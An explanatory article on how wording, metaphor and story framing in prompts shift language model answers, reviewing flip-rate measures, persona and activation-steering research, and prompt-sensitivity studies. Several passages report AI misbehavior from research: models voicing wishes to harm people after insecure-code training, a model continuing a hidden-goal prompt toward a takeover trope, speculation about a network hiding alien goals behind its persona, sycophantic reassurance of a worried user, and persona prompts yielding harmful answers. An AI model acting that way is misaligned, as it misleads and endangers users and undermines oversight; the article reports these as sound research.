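# How narrative and metaphor framing in prompts changes language model outputs, and how far prompts serve as a control for users

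## What a prompt is and what counts as framing

A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how someone presents the facts, not by a change in the facts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described such effects in people in 1981. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, show something similar. Their answers can change when someone rewords the same facts, puts them in a story or describes them through a metaphor. This matters to anyone who takes advice from a model. It also matters to people who rely on wording to control a model, because most of them have almost no other way to do so.

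### From text to answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, building the answer one token at a time.

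Türkoğlu (2026) explains to engineers in *Large Language Models* that the weights stay fixed during prompting. The model computes P(next token | text so far; weights), and a user can change the text but not the weights.

The model converts text into probabilities through activations, intermediate numbers that it computes afresh for every input. A mechanism called attention makes the activations for one token depend on the other tokens around it. In Türkoğlu's example, the model processes the word "bank" differently when "river" is nearby. Any framing effect must occur because different words produce different activations, which in turn produce different probabilities.

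Developers have other ways to change what a model does. Pre-training produces the initial weights by making the network predict the next token across a huge collection of text and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning changes those weights through further training, for instance with example answers or with rewards for answers that people prefer. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a chosen set of numbers to the activations while the model runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning as reshaping a landscape, prompting as changing the starting point on it, and steering as deflecting the path. The comparison is loose, but it correctly implies that a prompt leaves the model itself unchanged, so deleting the prompt removes its effect.

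### Who writes the prompt

It is more useful to define a "prompt" as all the text a model receives before it answers than as the message a user types, which is the everyday meaning. The user's message may be a small part of that text.

The top layer of a prompt is the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or operator places ahead of the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, divides this layer into system messages, which come from OpenAI, and developer messages, which come from whoever built the application. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls the companies and individuals that build on its models "operators," and its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) notes that users may be unable to see what operators have written. Anthropic also writes system prompts for its own apps, which give facts about its current products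 and encourage certain behaviors, such as discussing topics objectively. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for other chats.

The user's saved instructions come next, and the product applies them automatically. ChatGPT calls them custom instructions, and OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends using them for stable preferences, such as a professional role or a tone, and putting the specific task in the chat message. They can be up to 1,500 characters long on the two cheapest plans and 5,000 on the others. The user's control over them is less certain than it looks, because OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* states in one place that an edit takes effect in existing conversations and in another that it affects only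 future ones. A separate memory feature can supply details from earlier chats.

The user's message comes next, along with the earlier conversation, including the model's own replies. When a conversation grows too long, ChatGPT drops part of it, and OpenAI admits that the user may not know which part the model still has.

Finally, a prompt can include retrieved text, meaning documents, search results and the output of other programs. A user or software chooses to fetch this text, but its author may be unknown to everyone involved.

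Companies train their models to rank these layers. In OpenAI's scheme, a system message outranks a developer message, which outranks a user message, and text from tools has no authority by default. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to treat instructions inside a shared document as information and not as commands. But these rankings apply to instructions, and a frame need not be an instruction. For example, a search result can describe a medicine as a gamble without telling the model to do anything. The ranking doesn't prevent that wording from affecting the answer, because the network receives all the layers as tokens.

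A research finding about "a model" may actually be about that model under one particular system prompt. The 2026 paper *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* counts a stored system prompt as part of the AI system but not part of the model, because the prompt contains no weights.

### Four changes to a loan request

Suppose a bank employee gives a model this file: "The applicant earns $4,000 a month and was late with 2 of her last 24 loan payments. She asks for $10,000 to replace a delivery van. Approve or decline?" The employee could change the text in four ways.

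| Change | The loan request afterwards | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The same words, with one item per line | Words, frame, facts |
| Paraphrase | "The applicant's monthly income is $4,000, and 2 of her last 24 loan payments arrived late. She wants to borrow $10,000 for a replacement delivery van. Should the bank approve or decline?" | Frame, facts |
| Frame | "... was on time with 22 of her last 24 loan payments ..." | Facts |
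| Facts | "... was late with 6 of her last 24 loan payments ..." | The rest of the file |

The bank should want a different answer after the last change, since the applicant is now a worse risk. A different answer after a change of format or a paraphrase is noise, and researchers call a model's tendency to produce it prompt sensitivity. A change of frame is harder to classify. "Late with 2 of 24" and "on time with 22 of 24" describe the same record, so a consistent decision-maker would treat them alike, but the first wording emphasizes the failures and the second the successes.

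In practice, framing is hard to separate cleanly from paraphrase and from changes of fact. A new frame always needs new words, so every reframing adds some paraphrase noise. Separating frame from fact is harder. *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAGILE, a large set of test cases in which the presentation changes while the facts are meant to stay the same. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". The paper treats all three as the same underlying facts. A strict reader could object that the last version drops the claim of harm, and that a moderator who decides differently after reading it is responding to a different report. Hwang and colleagues had another language model score whether each variant kept the facts, and compared a language model's scores with human judgments. Such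 checks are important because an experiment whose frames also change the facts measures something other than framing.

Framing can also change the request while the file stays the same. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) hold the input fixed and vary only the instruction, so the model judges the same pair of sentences under a prompt that stresses either support or contradiction. The bank employee would do this by adding "look first for signs that she will repay" or "look first for signs that she will not". Whether it is still the same request after such an addition is a matter of judgment, and probably of degree.

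### Metaphors and stories

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another. Linguists call the thing being described the target and the thing used to describe it the source. Following George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann (2026) write in *Not all ANIMALs are equal* that the target tends to be abstract and the source concrete.

The standard example is a study of people, *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), which used two versions of a report on crime in an invented city, Addison. One opened with "Crime is a wild beast preying on the city of Addison" and the other with "Crime is a virus infecting the city of Addison". Crime is the target of both metaphors, and the source is a beast or a virus. To find out what solutions each source suggests, Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal beast or virus. People who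 imagined a virus wanted to find where it came from, stop the spread and educate residents, while those who imagined a beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it. The metaphor could carry these ideas of a solution over to crime without giving any statistic about crime or argument for a policy. In a later version, reproduced in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, only one word differs, with crime described as a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city.

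Metaphors drawn from the same source can still frame a subject differently. Otmakhova and colleagues point out that immigrants who "flood" a country and "waves" of immigrants who enrich it are both water metaphors, but the first suggests something to stop, while the second is closer to a feature of the landscape. They explain the difference with "semantic frames", the background situations that particular words evoke, which is a narrower, more technical sense of "frame" than in "framing effect". In the loan example, a metaphorical framing could be as slight as calling the $10,000 a lifeline or a bet.

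Narrative framing puts a request or its facts inside a story, or adds a story to them. A story needs characters, a sequence of events, and stakes (something a character could gain or lose). The loan file already has the beginnings of all three. A narrative version might name the borrower, put events in order and show that her livelihood is at risk: "Maria was halfway through her morning deliveries when the van died. She has been late with 2 of her last 24 loan payments. Without $10,000 for another van, she cannot work."

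The narrative version also adds facts. The original file never mentioned that she could not work without the van, and a careful lender might properly count that for or against her. Stories almost inevitably add facts, so narrative framing is harder to isolate than a swap of "late" for "on time". A cleaner version would keep the file word for word and present it as one that a fictional loan officer is reviewing. Even small increases in vividness raise the problem. Hwang and colleagues make the option "censor the post" more vivid by changing it to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading", which adds a consequence that the plain wording left out.

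### Counting flips

The simplest measure of a framing effect is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's decision changes between two versions of a prompt:

flip rate = (number of cases where the two decisions differ) ÷ (number of cases)

A model approves (A) or declines (D) each of ten invented loan files three times: in the original wording, in a neutral paraphrase, and in the "on time" frame.

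| File | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | A | D | A | D | A | A | D | A | D |
| Paraphrase | A | A | D | A | A | A | A | D | D | D |
| "On time" frame | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | D | D |

Comparing the original with the frame, the decision differs in files 3, 5, 8 and 9, so the flip rate is 4 in 10, or 40%. That figure means little until one knows how often any rewording would have changed the decision. Files 5 and 9 flip under the paraphrase as well, which gives a paraphrase baseline of 20%. The frame's effect beyond ordinary rewording is therefore about 20 percentage points. (With ten files, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Real tests use hundreds or thousands.)

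Some researchers instead use repeats of the identical prompt as the baseline. Even these produce flips, because the model picks tokens with some randomness. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) takes the majority decision over such repeats as the reference and subtracts the repeat flip rate from the flip rate for each altered version. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) likewise compares differences between frames with differences between repeated runs of one frame. Repetition is a weaker baseline than paraphrase because it accounts for sampling randomness but not for the noise that comes from any change of words. An effect that exceeds only this baseline could therefore still be plain prompt sensitivity.

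Studies also differ in how they build paraphrase baselines. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) studies prompts with two conflicting instructions of equal standing, and builds its "paraphrase floor" by changing only the phrase that connects them. Such small edits tend to give a low floor, which makes any effect above it look large.

Counting flips also fails to measure how far a model's probabilities move. If the probability of approving rises from 55% to 95%, the answer hasn't flipped, but a drop from 51% to 49% counts as a flip. Hwang and colleagues therefore add up the absolute changes in probability over the two options, which gives 0.8 for the rise and 0.04 for the drop, and treat 0.3 or more as a substantial shift.

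A flip rate doesn't show which way decisions moved. In the ten files, the paraphrase flipped two decisions, one each way, so approvals stayed at six. The "on time" frame flipped three files to approval and one to refusal, so approvals rose to eight. Kim and colleagues stress the difference between a prompt that merely changes outputs and one that moves them toward what it emphasizes. But even a shift in one direction doesn't settle whether the user controlled the model or only disturbed it. An employee who wanted more approvals got two more on balance, along with a refusal in file 9 that she had no reason to expect. An employee who wrote "on time" only because it sounded kinder got the same decisions without knowing that she had asked for anything.

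## Explanations of why a frame changes the answer, and tests of them inside models

Researchers have offered several explanations of why a model might decide the loan request differently when the bank employee writes "on time with 22 of 24" instead of "late with 2 of 24". In some explanations, the prompt serves as a clue to the kind of text the model is continuing or to the character who is answering. Others don't depend on the prompt's meaning, and attribute the change to word association or to how a large mathematical function responds to small changes in its input. More than one explanation could be true, but they differ on which frames should work and whether a user could foresee the result.

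### The prompt as evidence

During pre-training, a network has to continue documents without being told where they came from. A sentence about crime might open a police union's newsletter or an article in a public health journal, and the two continue differently. A network therefore predicts the next word better if it uses clues to a document's origin. On the inference account, the trained model still does this when someone asks it a question. It uses the wording as evidence of what kind of text it is continuing, and its answer averages over the kinds that remain possible.

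Call each possibility a reading. Then:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over readings of P(answer | reading) × P(reading | prompt)

The first factor is the probability of the answer if that reading were certain. The second is the weight the reading has, given this prompt. By Bayes' rule, that weight depends on how plausible the reading was beforehand and on how well it predicts the wording:

P(reading | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | reading) × P(reading)

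Suppose the crime report from Addison can be read as describing crime either as a threat or as a disease. To use invented numbers, punitive answers, such as longer prison sentences, have a probability of 0.8 under the threat reading and 0.3 under the disease reading.

| Wording | Weight of "threat" | Weight of "disease" | Probability of a punitive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Virus" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40 |
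| "Beast" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 |

With two readings, the effect equals the change in weight times the gap between the answers, here 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If either number is zero, the frame doesn't change how likely each answer is. Suppose the question were whether Addison should publish its crime statistics, and both readings made "yes" 90% likely. The model would answer "yes" 90% of the time under either metaphor, even though the metaphor shifted the weights just as much as before. So a frame that doesn't change the answer may still have changed how the model processed the text.

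A frame's effect also depends on how probable the reading already was. Raising the probability of the threat reading from 0.2 to 0.8 changes its odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. If the rest of the report had already lowered that probability to 0.01, the same factor would raise it only to about 0.14, and the share of punitive answers would rise from about 0.31 to 0.37. A frame should therefore have most influence where the rest of the prompt leaves the reading uncertain.

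On this account, a framing effect need not be a malfunction, because in the documents the model learned from, wording did help predict what came next. But the bank wants a judgment of the applicant, and the choice of "on time" mostly gives information about the employee.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the account into a formula that can fail. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether various statements were something it would say. Before each question they placed up to 128 earlier exchanges whose answers all fitted one persona, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. They also steered the model's activations toward or away from that persona. Their formula for how strongly the model favors the persona is:

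log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples in the prompt, m is the steering strength, and b reflects how likely the persona was at the start. The researchers fitted a, b, γ and α to the data. The constant α makes each additional example count less than the one before.

Converting log odds into a probability gives an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. With invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the persona's answers is 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 16 to 4.

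Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on steering strengths they had left out of the fitting, and its predictions correlated with the model's measured probabilities at 0.98. It also predicted how many examples it took for the model to adopt the persona (a correlation of 0.97). These results support their idea that prompting adds evidence, steering shifts the starting odds, and the two effects add together.

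It is weaker evidence about framing, because the prompts contained dozens of examples of the answer being tested, and a metaphor gives no such explicit examples. Each test also had only two options, the persona or its absence, and the formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual prompts. Still, if frames accumulate in the same way, a user could add several cues with almost no effect, then add one more and see the answer flip.

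There is reason to doubt that models follow Bayes' rule, which gives the same result whatever order the evidence comes in. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, cite earlier findings that models weigh evidence by its position in the prompt and are Bayesian only on average over different orders. They also compared models' probabilities with the correct ones in an animal guessing game and in ProteinWorld, an invented world where experiments give clues to a protein's class. The models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Models that could reason at length did far better, and when they could also run code, they came close to following the rule even on problems that have no exact formula. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that among models that had only been pre-trained, larger and more capable ones came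 closer to the rule.

The results from Filbry and colleagues don't show that reasoning models are immune to frames, because the models were given explicit hypotheses and data. A model could do that arithmetic perfectly and still never list "this report treats crime as a threat" among its own hypotheses. The inference account holds up best as a description of average behavior. Its weakness is that nobody observes a reading directly, so a researcher could invent readings to explain almost any result afterward. Bigelow and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing their personas in advance.

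### The prompt as a cue to a character

The explanations so far concern the situation a prompt suggests, but a prompt can also suggest who is answering. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, because it can't continue a novel or a forum thread well without predicting what the people in it would say. Post-training, the fine-tuning that makes the network into a product, then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. In their account, a user mainly interacts with this character, and its traits largely explain the product's behavior. They stress that many others had the idea before them.

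Their most interesting evidence comes from training that had unexpectedly wide effects. After researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it produced statements about wanting to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered that the United States has 38 states. Both results make sense if the network infers what sort of person would write the training text, but they are hard to explain if training teaches isolated habits. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's code is probably malicious, and someone who uses the old bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century. The wider harm disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code (inoculation prompting), presumably because obeying a request is no sign of malice.

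Other evidence comes from slips, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. In another test, Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example in stories about AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal, but a network completing a familiar character would easily produce it.

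Researchers can also look for characters in a model's activations. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method for finding traits such as evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make things up. The researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then its opposite, and record the activations each time. The difference between the two sets of activations is the persona vector. To test whether the vector causes the trait, they add it to the activations during an unrelated conversation. Adding the "evil" vector makes the model start talking about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector makes it flatter the user.

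They then wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. The prompts changed activity along the vector before the model began its reply, and that early activity predicted how the reply would turn out. This is direct evidence that a prompt can set a character before the answer begins. But the prompts openly encouraged the trait, and the experiments used two models with only 7 and 8 billion weights. A kinder phrase in a loan file might change activity along such a vector only slightly or not at all.

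Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to locate the default character itself in models' activations. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and averaged the activations for each role. The main dimension along which roles differed was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fanciful figures lay toward one end, and reviewers and consultants toward the other. The models' ordinary answers, given without any role, lay almost at the extreme of the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for ordinary answers minus the average for the roles. A model's position on the axis shows roughly how far it has moved from its default character.

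Part of this structure seems to predate post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two models that had only been pre-trained along the axis and had them complete "My job is to", the completions shifted toward helpful professions such as therapist and consultant, and away from religious callings. This fits the claim that post-training selects and refines a character the network could already simulate.

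Lu and colleagues next tracked the models' positions on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns, with a stronger model playing the user. All three models stayed near their default when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI, even though nobody was trying to manipulate them. In one conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality."

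The drift depended mostly on the user's latest message. A numerical summary of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. So the character depends less on earlier turns than the word "drift" suggests, and an ordinary request can pull it back. In one test, the first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. Qwen gave unethical help at first, but a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to its normal range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the runs.

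Moving away from the default also makes harm more likely. Lu and colleagues used prompts that tell the model to be someone who would go along with a harmful request. With these prompts, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, against at most 4.5% for the harmful question alone. The prompts are instructions as well as frames, so the gap overstates what framing alone could do. In another experiment, the model first answered a harmless question in a role, then received a harmful request in a separate turn. The further the first reply lay from the default, the more often the second was harmful (the correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model). Distance doesn't fully explain the harm, since an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the default and the demon does more harm.

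To test whether a model's position on the axis affects its answers, Lu and colleagues stopped its activations from falling below a value typical of the Assistant. This cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. So in these models at least, persona prompts draw out harmful answers partly by moving the model along this axis. None of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning, and the users in the conversations were simulated.

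Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a product's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network, which they call a shoggoth, might have alien goals of its own and use the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network might be like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, post-training might create a simple "router" that switches between characters, for instance to whichever keeps the user engaged, even though no character has that aim.

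Another possibility is that the network is simulating a whole story in which the Assistant is a character, and in some stories a helpful character becomes corrupt. The answer would then depend on the plot, so knowing the Assistant's traits wouldn't be enough to predict it.

One of their experiments counts against pure simulation. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and a task about poisoning a city's water. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model complete the user's sentence. It wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. In many variants of this test, the pre-trained model it was built from treated the two outcomes about equally. A neutral simulator would not favor either outcome when writing the user's text, so post-training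 must have changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's lines.

The theory is also hard to refute. Marks and colleagues suggest that when a model outputs that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, the network is trying to play a competent character but lacks the ability. They may well be right, but if every mistake unlike a human's is explained this way, few mistakes could count against the theory.

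### Word association

Word association is a simpler explanation that doesn't involve readings or characters. In ordinary text, "virus" often appears near "spread", "prevention" and "treatment". A model that has learned these associations could favor preventive policies after reading "crime is a virus" without representing crime as a disease in any deeper sense.

The best-known support for this view comes from tests of whether models understand metaphors. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, gave seven open models pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first. In the original pairs the answer turned on a metaphor. In a second version, another language model had rewritten the metaphors in literal language. If metaphor were the hard part, the literal version should have been easier. For the strongest model, Qwen2.5-72B, it was harder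 in all five test sets:

| Test set | Correct with metaphor | Correct with literal rewording | Edits between sentences, metaphor | Edits between sentences, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4% | 88.6% | 6 | 24 |
| IMPLI | 95.0% | 87.6% | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5% | 88.6% | 101 | 108 |
| FLUTE | 87.5% | 86.7% | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2% | 80.6% | 27 | 36 |

The last two columns give the average number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other. People had built most of the original pairs by swapping a word or two, so rewording increased this number. It also made the sentences slightly longer. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect performance more than metaphor does.

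The table supports them only in part. Accuracy fell wherever overlap fell, but the differences between test sets don't fit this pattern. Meta4XNLI has the least overlap and the longest sentences, yet the model did better on it than on FLUTE or Fig-QA. Meta4XNLI is also the only set with naturally written sentences, so it is probably the best guide to ordinary prompts.

Some of the rewordings still contained metaphors, and others changed the meaning. One replaced Chanel's "muse" with a model who worked for the company, so "She was Chanel's muse" no longer followed. In another pair, "Her mind is a steel trap" was supposed to imply that the woman remembers everything, however insignificant. The literal version said that she has an excellent memory. Qwen answered that the conclusion didn't follow, and a strict reader might agree. So the study gives good reason to distrust high scores on metaphor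 tests, but it doesn't show that metaphors act on a model only through word association. It also measured comprehension, and a model could understand a metaphor that doesn't affect its decisions, or be affected by one it doesn't understand.

If models represent frames as something more abstract than words, the representation should be in their activations. Asghari and Nenno (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*, looked for two frames that George Lakoff uses to explain political morality. In the "strict father" frame, authority is a source of discipline, and in the "nurturing parent" frame, it is a source of care.

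Asghari and Nenno first located where Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses the name of the frame. They gave the model a sentence that began by naming one of the frames and continued "misbehavior is met with". The model completed it with punishment for the strict father and with empathy for the nurturing parent. They then replaced the frame's name with random noise, which ruined the completion, and restored the original activations one place at a time. The right word came back when they restored either the end of the frame's name in the early layers or the last token of the prompt in the later layers (layers are the successive stages of the computation). This suggests that the model processes the name's meaning early on and then carries the result to the point where it predicts the next word.

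Next they turned to stories that evoked a frame without using the words "strict" or "nurturing". They trained a simple classifier on the activations at layer 17, about halfway through the network. Using one number out of 4,096, it told strict-father stories from others with an F1 score of 0.81 on stories it hadn't seen, and nurturing-parent stories with a score of 0.88. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.)

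There is only weak evidence that a single number tracking a frame represents an abstract concept. Each group had about 39 stories, with a fifth of them set aside for testing. The word "father" appeared in every strict-father story, and "discipline" appeared 22 times. Asghari and Nenno warn that the classifier may be detecting authority or punishment rather than the whole frame. A classifier also shows only that the information is present in the model, and the number might never affect the model's decisions.

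### Small changes to a large function

The remaining explanation sets meaning aside completely. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a function that turns a list of numbers into the log probability of the next token. Let h₀ be the activations for one prompt, h₁ the activations for another prompt with the same meaning, and y the token that gives the answer. If h₀ and h₁ are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its slope, gives:

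log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient, which records how steeply the output changes in each direction. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then sets an upper limit:

|log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Within the accuracy of the approximation, the answer can change by at most the steepness times the distance between the two prompts. It may change by much less, just as someone can walk sideways across a hill without gaining height.

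The limit would be low if the model moved prompts with the same meaning closer together as it processed them. Liu and Chu found a similar pattern in an image classifier they trained, where pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through most of its stages. In the language models, prompts with the same meaning moved further apart. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between them grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to keep the limit low.

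To test whether the distance matters, Liu and Chu ran one prompt, overwrote its activations at a chosen layer with those from the other prompt, and let the model finish. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in the correct answer's log probability was 2.49 without this step, a twelvefold difference in probability. The gap fell to 1.66 when they intervened a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 halfway, and to 0.73, about a twofold difference, at three quarters.

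The experiment shows that the gap passes through these activations. It is weaker evidence about the role of distance, because almost any theory would predict that copying one prompt's activations into another brings the outputs closer together. The approximation also holds for small distances, so it is unreliable for the large distances that are Liu and Chu's main finding. They tested eleven models, none with more than 4 billion weights.

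They also found that typing errors usually moved the activations more than stray spaces and punctuation did, and that paraphrases moved them least. Typing errors probably have this effect because a misspelled word breaks up into unfamiliar tokens. In nine of the eleven models, the template around a question (for instance, whether it opened with "Please answer the following question") explained more of the variation in the answer token's raw score than the question did. A template can raise the scores of options A, B, C and D together without changing the model's choice. Still, text that a user regards as incidental can have a large effect on the scores from which the model picks its answer.

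### Where the explanations part ways

Different answers for "beast" and "virus" are consistent with all four explanations, but testing small changes to the Addison report could distinguish between them.

Word association predicts that a word like "virus" should change the answers even when it has nothing to do with crime. To test this, a researcher could delete the metaphor and add that the city's hospital had treated forty people for a stomach virus. If preventive answers rose as much as they did with the metaphor, association would be enough to explain the effect. The inference account predicts little change, since a stomach virus is poor evidence about the view of crime in the report. It also predicts that the effect should persist in a version that uses no medical words but describes crime as passing from one person to the next, with each new case starting several more. Association predicts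 a much weaker effect in that version.

The persona account differs from the others in predicting spillover. If a prompt changes which persona answers, it should also change later answers on other subjects, along with the tone and the readiness to refuse. If "beast" changes only the model's reading of Addison, a question about tax law in the next message should get the usual answer. Lu and colleagues found this kind of spillover when they assigned a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second, but their prompts assigned the roles openly, so the result may not extend to a one-word metaphor.

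Adding information to the prompt is a good test of the inference account. If the account is right, a paragraph that makes clear what is driving crime in Addison should shrink the gap between "beast" and "virus", because the model no longer has to infer the cause from the metaphor, while a paragraph of the same length about the city's parks should not. The persona account gives no particular reason to expect this difference, and neither does word association unless the added paragraph happens to contain the relevant words.

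Of the four explanations, only Liu and Chu's analysis allows that a typing error could matter more than a metaphor. It can estimate the size of a change from measurements inside the model, but it does not predict that "beast" will favor punishment over prevention. If "beast" still produced more punitive answers than "virus" in nearly all of a hundred neutral paraphrases of the rest of the report, sensitivity to small changes could not fully explain the effect. If the direction varied from one paraphrase to the next, that sensitivity might be a sufficient explanation, and choosing a metaphor to get a particular answer would give a user no more control than making a typing error.

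## Experiments that change only format or phrasing

A framing effect has to exceed the noise from changes of format and phrasing that leave the meaning alone. The standard experiment for measuring that noise takes one set of test questions, puts them to a model in many wordings that ask for the same thing, and compares the scores. The usual summary is the spread:

spread = accuracy with the best wording − accuracy with the worst wording

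When only a prompt's format or phrasing changes, published spreads in model scores range from less than 1 percentage point to 76. The spread depends on the model, the task and the scoring method, often more than on the size of the edit.

### From capital letters to a single character

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, defined the spread and wrote a program, FormatSpread, to estimate it. The program changes only capitals, spacing, punctuation and numbering style. In the loan file, it might turn "Monthly income: $4,000" into "MONTHLY INCOME - $4,000". Across 53 tasks with ten formats each, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest they found, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points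 in one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least 2 in another.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of the instruction instead, using about 5,000 paraphrases, 39 tasks and 20 models. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average, but raised the performance of Flan-T5-XL, a larger model in the same family, by 46%.

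*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the smallest edit. Test prompts often show a few solved examples before the real question, and Su and colleagues changed only the character between those examples, trying 30 of them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, scores varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. On a test of common sense, Llama's scores varied more at 70 billion weights (40 points) than at 8 billion (29 points).

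GPT-4o had the largest spread on MMLU, from 79% with "@" down to 33% with "?", where guessing would give 25%. But its average over the 30 characters was 69%, with a standard deviation of 9 points, so the question mark was an outlier that alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A question mark between examples may also carry meaning. Naming the separator in the prompt raised Qwen's score by 14 points, which suggests that unclear boundaries between examples caused part of the problem.

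The spread is therefore a poor baseline for framing. It measures the gap between the best and worst wordings, which few users will happen to choose between, and it grows with the number of wordings tried. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the expected spread is about 6 points with ten wordings and 8 with thirty. The average flip rate between two ordinary paraphrases is a fairer baseline.

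Paraphrasing can also garble a question. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) reworded medical exam questions for GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models specialized in medicine. Substituting synonyms usually didn't change the answers, but restructuring sentences often did. For a 72-year-old smoker with a barrel chest, wheezing and more phlegm than usual, the model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from the original and synonym versions, but pulmonary edema from the restructured one. However, the method for finding synonyms also replaced "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", so some of the errors may come from questions that no longer made sense.

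### How much of it is bad scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring. One common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and counts the highest as its choice, without having the model write an answer. Another, which Mizrahi and colleagues used for two of their three groups of tasks, searches the written answer for an exact string. Either method can mark a right answer wrong when a new template leads the model to express it differently.

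Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when its answers were scored by probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, marked them against the key, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent across templates, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

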